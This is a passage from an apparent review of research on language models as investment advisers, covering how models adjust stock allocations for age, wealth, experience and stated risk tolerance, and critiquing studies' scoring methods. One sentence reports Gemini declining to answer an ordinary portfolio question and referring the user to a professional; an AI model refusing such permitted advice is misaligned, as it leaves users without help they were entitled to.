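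Planners' scoring forms also give richer clients higher scores, while the basic life-cycle formula gives them a lower equity share if their future earnings are the same. The need to protect a minimum standard of living is a good reason for caution with poor clients. But at least half of each model's gap lies between average and above-average wealth (10 of 16 points for GPT-4o, 14 of 23 for Gemini and 12 of 24 for Llama), and that need can't explain this part.

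The remaining claim is that people become less averse to risk as they get richer. Models playing investors with above-average wealth scored around 30, which for a long-term investor means at least 80% in stocks. When the investor had average wealth, they scored between 17 and 19, which means 60% at most, a difference of at least 20 percentage points. Wachter and Yogo's estimates imply that, among American households that own stocks, those with ten times the wealth have an equity share only about 4 points higher, so if the models were imitating people, they exaggerated the difference.

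GPT-4o also answered as if poorer investors would need their money sooner. Its most frequent time score for below-average wealth was 9, which requires withdrawals that start within three years and continue for at least 11 years. That fits some people with little money, but not a 25-year-old with small retirement savings. Gemini's time score stayed at 18 for all three levels of wealth.

Describing the investor as having "average wealth" lowered the score by 5.5 points for GPT-4o, 3 for Gemini and 1 for Llama, compared with giving no details about the investor. The models may treat a typical investor as richer than average, which would be accurate. But the prompt also changed from "an individual investor" to "an individual with average wealth". Dropping the word "investor" could itself have lowered the score, because investors are on average more willing to take risks than people in general.

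### Age

The scores fall with age, in line with nearly all the norms, but perhaps not by enough to change the portfolio. Gemini's most frequent score is 24 for investors in their 20s and 22 for those in their 50s. If the cutoff between 60% and 80% in stocks lies between those two scores, the recommended share of stocks drops by 20 percentage points; otherwise, it stays the same. The "100 minus age" rule would cut that share by 30 percentage points between the ages of 25 and 55.

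All three models also shortened the time horizon for people in their 50s, usually to withdrawals starting in 6 to 10 years, which fits someone approaching retirement. The shorter horizon alone doesn't change the category, because Schwab's chart puts the resulting time score of 15 in the same row as the maximum of 18.

A larger problem is that the models gave more cautious answers to questions about risk tolerance when playing older investors. The norms lower an older client's equity share because of reduced risk capacity, even if the client's tolerance hasn't changed. An adviser who took such a score at face value and then reduced the equity share again for age would count age twice.

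Cho and colleagues tested nobody over 60, so two of the three cuts in Vanguard's 2001 schedule, at 60 and 75, fall outside the tested range.

Every model's score changed less with age than with wealth or experience, although the norms support an adjustment for age more strongly than for either of the others. The comparison is rough because there is no clear way to equate a number of years with a step from average to above-average wealth. The relative size of these effects matters for young beginners, on whom the norms conflict. Youth raised the score and inexperience lowered it, and inexperience had the larger effect in all three models. The researchers named only one characteristic at a time, so we can't determine from their results what score the models would give a client who is both young and inexperienced.

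### Whom the models resemble by default

In *AI and Perception Biases in Investments*, Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues (2025) asked 1,272 Americans to rate stocks, bonds and cash from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and put the same questions to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. With no personal details in the prompt, GPT-4's average ratings were 4.6 for stocks, 4.0 for bonds and 2.9 for cash, compared with human averages of 3.8, 3.6 and 3.1.

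The researchers split the people into eight groups by gender, age (above or below 39) and income (above or below about $54,000). For each of 150 runs, they found which group's ratings matched best. Young people with high incomes were the best match in 83% of the runs, although they made up only about a quarter of the human sample. Most of these runs matched young high-income men.

GPT-4's average rating for stocks was higher than that of any human group, including its best match, young high-income men, whose average was 4.2. The method may therefore have simply picked the group that liked stocks most, even if the match was poor. However, when asked to describe the person it was playing, GPT-4 mostly reported a young age and a high income, which supports the idea that it was answering as such a person.

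To test whether GPT-4 simply favoured stocks or was imitating young, rich investors, Fedyk and colleagues added invented examples to the prompt in which young, rich people disliked stocks and older, poorer people liked them. GPT-4's ratings moved towards cash, and with 20 examples more than half of the runs matched older people with low incomes. A model that simply favoured stocks should have kept rating them highly, so the researchers conclude that GPT-4 was imitating young, rich investors, though they call the evidence suggestive. But they made the examples by reversing ratings from earlier runs. If most of those ratings were favourable to stocks, as seems likely, most of the reversed ones were unfavourable, and a model that just copied the typical example would have shifted in the same direction.

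The results for prompts that did specify gender, age and income are easier to interpret. Across the eight groups and three investments, GPT-4's average ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the human ones, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. For stocks alone, the correlation was 0.78. Six differences between groups were statistically significant in both sets of answers, and five of them had the same direction in both. The exception was bonds, which men rated higher than women did, whereas GPT-4 rated them higher when answering as a woman.

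A high correlation shows that the model ranked the groups in roughly the right order, but it could be just as high if the model exaggerated every difference. The human ratings help explain why age had so little effect on the scores in Cho and colleagues' experiment. People with high incomes rated stocks 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than people of the same gender and age group with low incomes. Age made almost no difference, except among high-income men, where the younger group rated stocks 0.25 points higher. A model that had learned how people talk about stocks would therefore react more to income than to age, which is useful when it stands in for survey respondents but a weakness when it gives advice.

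### From a played investor to a real client

Models that answer as simulated people also tend to give answers that are too alike. In experiments with European survey questions, *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) found that when prompts included only demographic details, the models' responses to a statement about risk tolerance clustered on the most common answer. Adding some of the person's other survey responses made the spread more realistic, although too few of the simulated people disagreed with the statement. The models were also unrealistically good at calculating interest. They almost always answered correctly that €2,000 would grow to €2,420 in two years at 10% interest, while many real people forget about compounding.

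*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares people with models given no persona, using identical tasks involving risk. The models clustered in a narrow band, while the people were spread widely. An average score of 9 for beginners could therefore be roughly right for the group but badly wrong for a bold beginner.

Cho and colleagues suggest that if persona prompts work, models will be able to give advice that matches an investor's preferences. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the models never advised anyone. The models also date from 2024, so the size of the gaps is a poor guide to the advice a client would get from a current model.

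## Comparisons with scoring keys, rules of thumb and human advisers

Researchers need a standard for good advice to judge what a language model tells a beginner, whereas they can check a model that plays a beginner against the answers of real beginners. The standards they have used include a points formula, the choices of professional advisers and rules of thumb such as "100 minus age". All of these have faults, which account for some of the models' apparent errors.

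### A points formula

Chawla and colleagues asked eight models for risk scores on 1,720 invented client profiles, which they call FinRiskEval. Their scoring key counts debts and emergency savings as well as age, liquid net worth and knowledge, and totals run from −14 to 28. Clients with 5 points or fewer count as conservative, those with 6 to 15 as moderate and those with 16 or more as aggressive.

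A model that follows this key should therefore treat clients differently by age, wealth and experience. Someone under 30 with more than $500,000 and extensive knowledge gets 6 points from these features, while someone over 50 with less than $100,000 and limited knowledge gets −3. The 9-point gap is about a fifth of the range and almost as wide as the moderate band. If both clients get 7 points from everything else, the first scores 13 and is rated moderate, while the second scores 4 and is rated conservative.

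The collection is less varied than its size suggests because Chawla and colleagues wrote only 43 financial descriptions and repeated each one under 40 names, covering ten countries and both genders.

The models overrated cautious clients. Their average scores for conservative profiles were 7 to 13 points above what the researchers call the ideal score, compared with 2 to 5 points above it for moderate profiles. For aggressive profiles, the averages were within about a point of the ideal.

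But the "ideal" scores of −5, 10 and 21.5 are each half a point below the middle of a band, not the scores that the key gives to the profiles being rated. If the conservative profiles earned 2 points on average, GPT-4o's average of 2.3 was almost exactly right, not 7 points too high. An average like that is quite likely. Picking the points for every feature at random gives an average total of nearly 8, so most combinations that land in the conservative band lie near its upper border, and a client has to score low on most features to reach −5.

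The bands that the models' averages fell in are more informative. For conservative profiles, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and two Llama models averaged between 2 and 4 points, which is in the right band. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 5.3, just above the border, while Mistral Small and GPT-4o mini averaged 6.5 and 7.7, which would classify a conservative client as moderate. For the moderate and aggressive profiles, all eight averages were in the right band. So some models probably scored conservative clients too high, but by much less than 7 to 13 points.

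The test also required little judgement, because the prompt contained most of the formula. It listed the possible points for each feature and asked for the total, so the models did not have to work out whether wealth or knowledge should count. But it gave few of the cut-offs. For age, it gave the possible scores of 2, 1 or 0 and left the models to guess which ages earned each. The prompt also contradicts the paper's scoring key on one feature. The key subtracts 2 points from clients who invest more than 30% of their income each month, whereas the prompt adds a point for those who invest more than 20%.

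Chawla and colleagues break down their results by country and gender but not by age, wealth or knowledge, so we can't tell whether the models gave those last three too much or too little weight. The differences between countries were fairly small, with GPT-4o's average score ranging from 10.9 for Chinese profiles to 12.0 for Indonesian ones. No model consistently favoured one gender. The paper's abstract describes differences by country and gender as violations of AI and finance regulations, but its discussion calls them relatively small.

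### Swiss bankers in 2023

*How good are LLMs in risk profiling?* (Hens and Nordlie, 2024) compared professionals' and models' ratings of the same ten briefly described clients. About 48 employees of one Swiss bank rated the clients from 1 (least able to take risk) to 5. ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, rated each client 16 times over eight weeks in late 2023. Both models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the cases still show how little an adviser can conclude from age and wealth alone.

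The bankers gave an average rating of 2.5 to a 24-year-old student who had inherited 350,000 francs and wanted to keep most of it as a reserve until starting work. ChatGPT's average was 2.3. Both gave an average of 1.5 to a 65-year-old retiree with 1.6 million francs, a paid-off house and a deep distrust of banks. A 33-year-old lawyer with 500,000 francs, who wanted substantial growth and liked cryptocurrencies, averaged 4.8 from the bankers and 4.5 from ChatGPT. The student would have had the highest rating if only age counted, and the retiree if only wealth did. Both sets of ratings depended more on what the clients wanted and when they needed the money.

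ChatGPT's ratings differed significantly from the bankers' for four of the ten clients, and Bard's for two. Hens and Nordlie argue that the differences matter little financially. They converted each rating into an equity share, starting at 0% for a rating of 1 and adding 25 percentage points per step. They then assumed that the bankers' average was right for the client and calculated the cost of using the chatbot's share instead, expressed as a yearly return. The median cost was 0.11% for ChatGPT and 0.12% for Bard, about a tenth of what Swiss private banks charge for advice.

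Moderate errors have a low estimated cost under this calculation because the cost grows with the square of the error. For an architect with two young children, little knowledge of investing and little appetite for risk, the bankers gave a rating of 3.0 and ChatGPT gave 2.1. Those ratings correspond to 50% and less than 30% in stocks, but the estimated cost of the difference is only 0.26% a year.

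The bankers' ratings of the same client varied more than ChatGPT's did across repeated runs. Their ratings of the student ranged from 1 to 5, which the conversion rule translates to anywhere from 0% to 100% stocks. ChatGPT's ratings of any one client stayed within one point. The bankers' range was wider partly because there were more bankers than ChatGPT runs, and ratings can be consistent but still wrong. According to the University of Zurich's *LLM's in Risk Profiling* (2025), a summary of the research, the chatbots relied on general rules and often missed details specific to the client.

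### Private-bank advisers and seven portfolios

*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) made a larger comparison, using portfolio choices instead of ratings. It used answers from 190 advisers at private banks in Western Europe, who read descriptions of ten fictional clients and chose one of seven portfolios for each. The share in stocks rises from 19% in Portfolio 1 to 86% in Portfolio 7, an average of about 11 percentage points per step. The clients were aged 25 to 74 and worth between £800,000 and £40 million.

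The researchers gave descriptions of the same clients to GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite. In one version of the prompt, they gave the model only the client's description. In the other, they also asked it to play one of the human advisers and listed that adviser's age, career and personal investments, but told it to ignore any personal bias.

The table combines the averages with estimates from the paper's main statistical model. The last three columns show how many portfolio steps the recommendation moves when one fact about the client changes and the others stay the same.

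| Who recommends | Average portfolio | Approximate equity share | Client 30 years older | Client £10 million richer | £1 million more to invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisers | 3.68 | 49% | −1.5 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| ChatGPT, client details only | 3.50 | 47% | −1.5 | −1.0 | +0.7 |
| ChatGPT, playing an adviser | 2.81 | 39% | −1.6 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Gemini, client details only | 2.53 | 36% | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
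| Gemini, playing an adviser | 3.02 | 41% | −1.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Both models were more cautious than the human advisers, though ChatGPT came close when given only the client's details. Adding an adviser's biography lowered ChatGPT's equity share by about 8 points and raised Gemini's by about 5 for the same clients. For ChatGPT, this irrelevant information changed the equity share by more than the gap between the model and the advisers.

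ChatGPT adjusted its advice for age about as much as the human advisers did. Thirty extra years lowered the equity share by roughly 17 points, a little over half of the 30 points that "100 minus age" would take off. Gemini, when given only the client's details, lowered it by about 7 points. Baeckström and Matkovskyy describe this version of Gemini as recommending more risk as age rises, but they misread their estimates. The positive number they refer to is the difference between Gemini's age effect and the advisers'. Adding that difference to the advisers' effect gives a flatter decline with age. Their second statistical model produces steeper declines for everyone, and Gemini's is again the flattest.

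The effect of wealth was less clear. ChatGPT chose safer portfolios for clients with a higher net worth and riskier ones for clients with more money to invest. Since richer clients in the study usually had more to invest, the two effects partly cancel out. For a client with £10 million more in total and £1 million more to invest, ChatGPT's recommendation falls by about a quarter of a step, and the advisers' hardly changes. In the persona experiment by Cho and colleagues, by contrast, wealth raised every model's risk score. But even the poorest client in the King's study had £800,000, so the best argument for giving poorer people fewer stocks, that they need to protect basic living costs, barely applies.

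The researchers didn't estimate an effect for investing experience. The closest evidence is that the human advisers' portfolio choices had a correlation of only 0.10 with how knowledgeable they thought the client was, compared with 0.40 for the client's perceived willingness to take risk and −0.41 for the client's age. Professionals, at least when advising rich people, seem to act in line with the norms and hardly lower the equity share for inexperience.

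All the estimates for individual characteristics are rough, because ten clients are too few to separate the effects of age, net worth, income, spending and the amount invested. The comparison between models and humans is more reliable, because it uses the same ten clients for both.

Baeckström and Matkovskyy also conclude that the models distinguished less between clients than the advisers did, because the models' choices were less spread out. Part of the difference in spread comes from the study's design, since the advisers' spread includes disagreements among 190 people about the same client, while each model's includes only variation among its own answers. A fairer test would compare how much each group's average recommendation changed from one client to the next.

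The paper also reports that the models rated the clients as less willing to take risk than the advisers did, based on a five-point scale. But it defines a 5 as much more willing than average in one place and much less willing in another. The models' ratings also ran in the opposite direction to the humans', as would happen if the two groups had read the scale differently.

The published version of the study covers nine models. *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), King's College London's summary of the study, reports that most were still more cautious than the advisers, but that some newer ones recommended more risk and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall distribution of human choices. So language models are not inherently too cautious. The study also compares new models with advisers who answered in late 2019 and early 2020, before the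 pandemic and the fall in bond prices that followed.

### What the caution costs

According to King's College London, £100,000 would grow to about £230,700 in 20 years under the average human recommendation, and to £189,100, or 18% less, under the most cautious model's recommendation. An adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the human figure to £190,300. If the fee were above 1.03%, the client would be better off with even the most cautious model, assuming its advice is free.

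The university also says that the extra caution did little to reduce long-term volatility. This part of the argument is weak. In the 2025 working paper, yearly volatility is 9.4% for the portfolio with 19% in stocks and 11.5% for the one with 86%, which would suggest that stocks add little risk. But in Schwab's historical figures, moving from 60% to 80% in stocks made the worst yearly loss about a third larger.

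The gap is small because of two choices in the working paper. Its bond index was nearly as volatile as its stock indexes (10.4% against about 12%), and its portfolio figures are simple weighted averages of each asset's volatility. These averages leave out the reduction in volatility from mixing assets that don't always fall together, which matters most for the cautious portfolios.

The returns come from the past ten years, when international stocks earned 12.4% a year and bonds lost 0.2%. Investors choosing a portfolio today can't count on that gap. With lower stock returns, the cautious models' advice would cost clients less, and after a long slump it might have saved them money. The published growth figure for the human advisers nearly matches the one in the working paper, so the final version probably relies on similar assumptions.

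Human advisers are also a doubtful standard. Baeckström and Matkovskyy build on *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017), which found that the identity of a Canadian client's adviser explained more about the riskiness of the client's portfolio than the client's own age, risk tolerance, time horizon and other characteristics did. Each adviser gave clients fairly similar portfolios, which resembled the adviser's own.

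Baeckström and Matkovskyy found the same tendency in their sample. When one adviser held 31 percentage points more in stocks than another, the first adviser's real clients held about 5 points more than the second's. The fictional clients help to rule out the possibility that clients who take more risk choose advisers who do the same, since every adviser advised the same ten people. With these fictional clients, the advisers' own investments made a clear difference only to how often they recommended the two riskiest portfolios. Older and more experienced advisers passed on less of their own preferences to their real clients.

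A model whose advice differs from the average adviser's could be tailoring it better or worse. To find out, researchers would need to know what was best for each client, which is the problem they hoped to avoid by asking professionals.

### A rule of thumb for a cautious couple

Rules of thumb are simpler to apply, but they can be misleading when the client has told the model more than the rule uses. Three finance professors, Chatterjee, Cude and Nicolini, asked seven free chatbots for household financial advice in August 2025 and published the results in the Journal of Financial Planning, according to Quartz. One question was about a 30-year-old couple with two children and $300,000 to invest. White, in *AI Financial Advice May Be More Dangerous Than You Think*, reports that six of the chatbots recommended putting between 15% and 40% in stocks, far below the 70% that "100 minus age" gives.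 The seventh, Gemini, declined to answer and suggested a professional.

This is a less serious error than it looks, because the prompt also said that the couple had a low risk tolerance and a ten-year time horizon, and "100 minus age" takes no account of either. The chatbots' answers are close to Schwab's two most cautious portfolios, so a client who called themselves cautious might get much the same advice from a mainstream broker.

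Life-cycle theory gives a different answer from both the broker and the chatbots. If the couple dislike risk twice as much as the investor in the earlier examples, their base share falls from 31% to about 15%. If their future earnings are worth $1 million today, the formula multiplies that base share by 4.3 and puts 67% of their savings in stocks. The calculation already includes their low risk tolerance, but their future wages outweigh it. The share would be lower if they planned to spend the money in ten years, for example on a house.

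Researchers who apply different standards can therefore reach opposite conclusions about similar advice. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues collected portfolios from 32 models for 64 investor profiles and concluded that the models could generally produce suitable advice. The profiles differed in investing experience and risk preferences, among other things, but not in age or wealth. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper that gave leading models one portfolio problem in the languages of 21 countries, finds that they follow the advice sold to ordinary investors rather than what academic finance recommends. The models also ignored the household's balance sheet when the prompt stated it. Such advice can pass a suitability test without accounting for the ratio of future earnings to savings, which is the main reason in life-cycle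 theory for treating young and old clients differently.

The differences among the six chatbots are worrying whatever the right allocation is. Their advice ranged from 15% to 40% in stocks, so the couple would hold between $45,000 and $120,000 of stock depending on which free service they used. If stocks fell by a third, they would lose $15,000 at the low end and $40,000 at the high end.

The professors then changed only the race and gender of the head of the household. Some chatbots gave the same answer each time, but others didn't. Quartz reports that DeepSeek recommended 75% in bonds when an African American man headed the household and 30% when a white man or a white woman did. Meta AI instead gave the African American man the highest share of stocks and the white woman the highest share of bonds.

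A 45-point difference is too large to dismiss, since the family's finances were the same, but it could be partly chance because answers vary between conversations. Repeating each prompt many times would show whether DeepSeek usually treats the two families differently. The opposite results from Meta AI suggest that chatbots don't all share one racial pattern, but they don't reduce any harm to a family using DeepSeek.

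### Concentration and cost

Most models recommend fewer stocks than professionals do, but Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann concluded in *Biased echoes* that AI advice increases investors' risk. They sent ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini 270 requests for help investing $10,000. The hypothetical investor was 15, 30 or 50 years old and willing to take few, some or many risks. The models had to name specific investments, so they could pick individual companies, whereas models in the King's study could only choose among seven ready-made portfolios.

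The researchers compared the answers with a fund that holds thousands of companies worldwide. All three models put over 93% of the stock investments in the United States, compared with 59% for the fund. More than half of the money went into individual stocks or funds whose managers try to beat the market, and the recommended investments cost more to own than the fund. Up to 28% went into the three stocks that investors had traded most in the previous three months, compared with 9% in the fund.

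None of these measures is the equity share, and the comparison fund consists entirely of stocks. Suppose one client puts $3,000 in a few American technology companies and $7,000 in a savings account, while another puts all $10,000 in the world fund. If technology stocks fall by 50% and the world fund by 30%, the first client loses $1,500 and the second loses $3,000. The first portfolio is safer overall, even though it scores worse on concentration. A third client, with $3,000 in the world fund and $7,000 in savings, has the same equity share as the first but would lose only $900. So a model can recommend too small an equity share for a client's circumstances and also choose the stocks badly.

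A client's age, wealth or experience doesn't justify concentrating their money in a few companies. Clients can take more risk by holding more of a diversified fund, or less by holding more cash. Picking a few companies adds risk without raising the return investors can expect, because they could remove that risk by spreading their money. Beginners are also less likely to notice the added risk.

The investor's age made little difference to the faults that Winder and colleagues measured, and the age differences followed no consistent direction across the models. The investor's stated willingness to take risk had a much larger effect. ChatGPT and Copilot, for example, put much less into heavily traded stocks when the investor was cautious. Wilks's lambda, which is roughly the share of the variation that a factor leaves unexplained, was 0.87 for age and 0.19 for willingness to take risk.

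Users can correct some of this themselves. When the prompt asked ChatGPT to avoid common mistakes such as poor diversification and active management, the American share fell by more than ten percentage points, to about 80%, and the preference for heavily traded stocks largely disappeared. Asking it only to avoid management fees helped less. Inexperienced investors are less likely to know which mistakes to mention, so they may not add such a request even though they need it most.

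Most of these tests used models that are now old, but newer models can also recommend concentrated portfolios. Winder and colleagues repeated the first experiment with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found even more concentration in a few industries, as well as higher costs. In *AI managed household portfolios*, models could choose stocks freely. ChatGPT 5.0 picked about twenty investments and put 18% to 20% of the money in the chipmaker Nvidia, while Gemini typically picked four or five stocks. Across the models, the portfolios had an average beta of 1.6, meaning that they tended to fall by 16% when the whole market fell by 10%. With stocks like these, an equity share of 40% carries about as much market risk as 64% in a broad index fund, so a portfolio with a low equity share may not be cautious.

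## Audits that vary many client details at once

People who ask for advice usually give several details, such as an age, a savings balance and a remark about risk. Cho and colleagues' persona prompts each contained only one. *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich, 2023) was an early attempt to compare the effects of different details, with four American clients saving for retirement. Two were 30 and would invest for 40 years, and two were 60 and would invest for five. In each pair, one client reported a high risk tolerance and the other a low one.

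GPT-4 recommended 90% in stocks for the risk-tolerant 30-year-old. Changing the risk tolerance to low cut that to 40%, while changing the age to 60 and the horizon to five years cut it only to 63%. A professional firm's automated advice service also started at 90% but responded more to age and horizon, recommending 55% for the client with low tolerance and 39% for the older client.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and four clients is a very small sample. Age and horizon also always changed together, so either could have caused the drop from 90% to 63%. Later audits fixed this flaw in the design.

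### Separating one detail from another

To separate the effects of different details, an audit can vary them independently, choosing each invented client's age without regard to income, investment horizon or anything else. The older and younger clients then have about the same mix of incomes, horizons and answers about risk, so a difference in the average advice they receive comes from age. Every client can also be used in every comparison. With three possible ages and three possible incomes, 1,000 clients split into about 333 for each age, and the same 1,000 split into about 333 for each income. Researchers who changed one detail at a time would need a new batch of clients for each detail to get equally precise answers.

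In these audits, the effect of age is only the difference in advice between clients of different ages who have the same horizon, income and answer to the risk question. A real 62-year-old usually has a shorter horizon than a real 28-year-old, so the advice the two get will differ by more than the age effect.

### How much the stated risk answer counts

*One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) applied the method to 1,000 invented clients aged 25 to 75, with incomes from $15,000 to $920,000 and savings from nothing to $8.2 million. The profiles also included debts, dependants, investment horizon, five levels of investing experience and a stated risk tolerance, from conservative to aggressive. The researchers generated the profiles with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each detail into equal slices, uses every slice equally often and combines the slices at random. OpenAI's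 GPT-4o and three models from its GPT-5.4 family (Nano, Mini and the full model) then divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency.

To find out which details drove the answers, Ross and Lo fitted a simpler statistical model that predicts the language model's allocations from the client's details. For each kind of investment, they tried two types of model and kept the one that better predicted allocations for clients it hadn't been fitted to. One type, the random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the client under 40?" A detail's importance is how much questions about it reduce the prediction error. The other type, ridge regression, adds up a separate effect for each detail, and the size of the effect is that detail's importance. Dividing each importance by the total gives shares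 that add up to 100%.

The stand-in explained 88% of the variation between clients in GPT-4o's stock allocations, so it is a fairly good guide to what GPT-4o did. The client's stated answer about risk had an importance share of 88.2%.

Ross and Lo summarise the shares in one number, feature concentration, which is the sum of their squares. If the stated risk answer has a share of 0.88 and three other details have 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03, then

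feature concentration = 0.88² + 0.06² + 0.03² + 0.03² = 0.78

which is the value they found for GPT-4o's stock allocations. Ten equally important details would give 0.1, and a single detail that decided everything would give 1.

The table gives the importance share of the stated risk answer for each model, with and without web search.

| Model | Stocks | Stocks, with search | Bonds | Bonds, with search |
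|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 43.1% |

Ross and Lo put the risk answer's share at 57% to 88% for most models, although for stocks it is slightly below that range in the two larger GPT-5.4 models. Age and horizon come second, and income barely matters. Ross and Lo call this reliance on one or two details "heuristic collapse".

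Importance in a random forest grows with the square of the effect, so other details can still matter when the risk answer has an 88% share. Suppose that going from conservative to aggressive adds 60 percentage points to the equity share and going from the oldest clients to the youngest adds 20. The importance shares would be about 90% and 10%, yet 20 points is the full difference between Schwab's moderate and moderately aggressive portfolios. If the stand-in models for stocks were random forests, all the other details together spread GPT-4o's stock allocations a little over a third as widely as the risk answer did, and the full GPT-5.4's about nine-tenths as widely. "Collapse" would then be a fair word for GPT-4o but an exaggeration for GPT-5.4.

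The shares also depend on which clients the researchers invent. If they had described every client's risk tolerance as moderate, the risk answer would have had no importance.

Researchers disagree about whether models are wrong to rely heavily on a client's answer about risk. Ross and Lo argue that no single detail should determine a portfolio, whatever the right portfolio is, because an adviser has to consider risk capacity as well as risk tolerance. In a later audit of 32 models, Fieberg and colleagues found the same reliance and, by Ross and Lo's account, considered it broadly appropriate. Life-cycle theory supports each side for a different kind of client. In Merton's formula for someone without wages, risk aversion is the only personal detail, so a retiree who lives off a large portfolio could reasonably get advice based mainly on attitude to risk. Ross and Lo's criticism is right for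 workers, because a worker's equity share should also depend on future earnings relative to savings, and this ratio varied enormously among the clients in their study.

Human advisers also rely on a client's stated answer about risk, but less. In a comparison by Rumpf and colleagues, cited in *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a language model's advice responded to that answer about three times as strongly as advice from professionals and amateurs did.

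### What web search changes

Ross and Lo repeated the experiment with web search. The model never used search when it was merely available, and used it for 0.7% of clients when the prompt encouraged it. So they required each model to look up interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions before answering.

With web search, the importance of the client's risk answer to GPT-4o's cash allocation halved, from 82% to 42%, but its importance to the stock and bond allocations changed little. All four models spread the money more widely when they could search, and the GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios. Two typical clients of the full GPT-5.4 had roughly 53% of their money in the same products without search and about 60% with it, probably because a search for current interest rates returns the same facts for every client.

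With search, GPT-5.4's portfolios became more alike, but its written explanations improved. Two models from other companies compared the explanations and mostly preferred those written with search, rating them more specific and more thorough. A client therefore can't conclude that her debts and dependants changed her portfolio just because a detailed explanation mentions them.

Two of Ross and Lo's results for search can't both be right. They report that search raised GPT-4o's feature concentration for stocks by 16%, which would take it from 0.78 to about 0.90. But their appendix shows the largest feature's share falling to 80.8%, which would limit the concentration to at most 0.69.

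### Age, income and time horizon

The GPT-5.4 results show which details mattered but not how much each one changed the advice. An experiment at Bond University in Australia, *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (Agliata and Hasso, 2026), comes closer to measuring that. It used 1,000 client profiles drawn at random from 17,496 possible combinations of nine details. The details included age (28, 45 or 62), annual income ($50,000, $120,000 or $300,000) and how long the client planned to invest (5, 15 or 30 years). Every client had $200,000 to invest. GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each received every profile five times, each time choosing a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks.

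The answers were stable. Depending on the model, 83% to 92% of clients got the same portfolio all five times, and no client got both the 30% and the 90% portfolio from the same model.

The client's investment horizon and answer about risk affected the recommendations far more than any other detail. Agliata and Hasso measured how much worse their statistical model predicted the recommendations when they left out one detail. A detail with three levels and no effect would score about 2. Across the language models, the risk answer scored between 4,987 and 7,144, the horizon between 4,533 and 5,493, income between 88 and 154, and age between 43 and 287.

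The horizon affected the advice nearly as much as the risk answer here, while in Ross and Lo's audit it ranked second, far behind the risk answer, for most models. The difference may be because the models here were newer. The prompt also stated each portfolio's largest past loss, up to 50% for the riskiest, which may have led the models to give more weight to a five-year horizon.

The first four rows of the table show how age and income changed the odds of a riskier portfolio, with all other details held constant. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The last three rows give the predicted chance of the 90% portfolio for a salaried, single white man with a moderate risk tolerance, an income of $300,000 and 30 years to invest for retirement.

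| | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds at 45, compared with 28 | × 0.43 | × 0.46 | × 0.58 |
| Odds at 62, compared with 28 | × 0.21 | × 0.43 | × 0.16 |
| Odds with $120,000 income, compared with $50,000 | × 4.99 | × 2.88 | × 2.15 |
| Odds with $300,000 income, compared with $50,000 | × 10.00 | × 5.16 | × 2.84 |
| Chance of the 90% portfolio at 28 | 9% | 55% | 26% |
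| Chance of the 90% portfolio at 45 | 4% | 37% | 17% |
| Chance of the 90% portfolio at 62 | 2% | 35% | 5% |

If a client aged 28 has a 50% chance of being recommended a riskier portfolio, an otherwise identical client aged 62 would have a 17% chance with GPT 5.5, 30% with Gemini and 14% with Claude. GPT 5.5 lowers the risk steadily with age, Gemini almost entirely before 45, and Claude mostly after 45.

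These age effects are small when measured by equity share. If the man in the table gets the 60% portfolio whenever he doesn't get the 90% one, his average equity share falls by about 6 percentage points between ages 28 and 62 with Gemini and Claude, and by 2 points with GPT 5.5. The "100 minus age" rule would lower it by 34 points. Agliata and Hasso also chose this client because his profile is close to the border between two portfolios, where a change in age has the largest effect.

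But the rule uses age as a proxy for the horizon and future earnings, and this man has stated both his horizon and his income. Under life-cycle theory, he should hold only stocks at all three ages. Even at 62, three more years of pay would be worth well over $800,000, so a base share of 31% of his total wealth comes to more than the $200,000 he has to invest. By that standard, the models were right to change their advice little with age but wrong to recommend so few stocks.

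All three models also responded to income in the direction the theory supports. Every client in the experiment had the same savings, so a higher income meant more human capital relative to savings. The models were also more cautious with clients who had dependants, which fits the idea of risk capacity.

In parts of the data, most clearly GPT 5.5's, clients who called themselves conservative always got the 30% portfolio, whatever their age, income or horizon. A conservative 28-year-old who earns $300,000 and is saving for retirement might dislike risk twice as much as the investor in the earlier examples. The life-cycle formula would still put all her savings in stocks, even if her future earnings are worth only $3 million today. An adviser might hesitate to go that far with a nervous client, but would at least mention her earnings.

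Claude, GPT 5.5 and Gemini all gave the same advice for 73% of the client profiles. Claude recommended the 30% portfolio to 28% of clients, compared with 49% for GPT 5.5 and 47% for Gemini. Its average equity share was 58%, compared with 51% for GPT 5.5 and 53% for Gemini. Claude also gave clients saving for education riskier portfolios than clients saving for retirement, while the other two models did the opposite. For the 45-year-old in the table, switching from GPT 5.5 to Gemini raises the chance of getting the 90% portfolio by 33 percentage points. Making the client 17 years younger raises it by 5 points with GPT 5.5 and 19 points with Gemini.

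### Gender, ethnicity and employment

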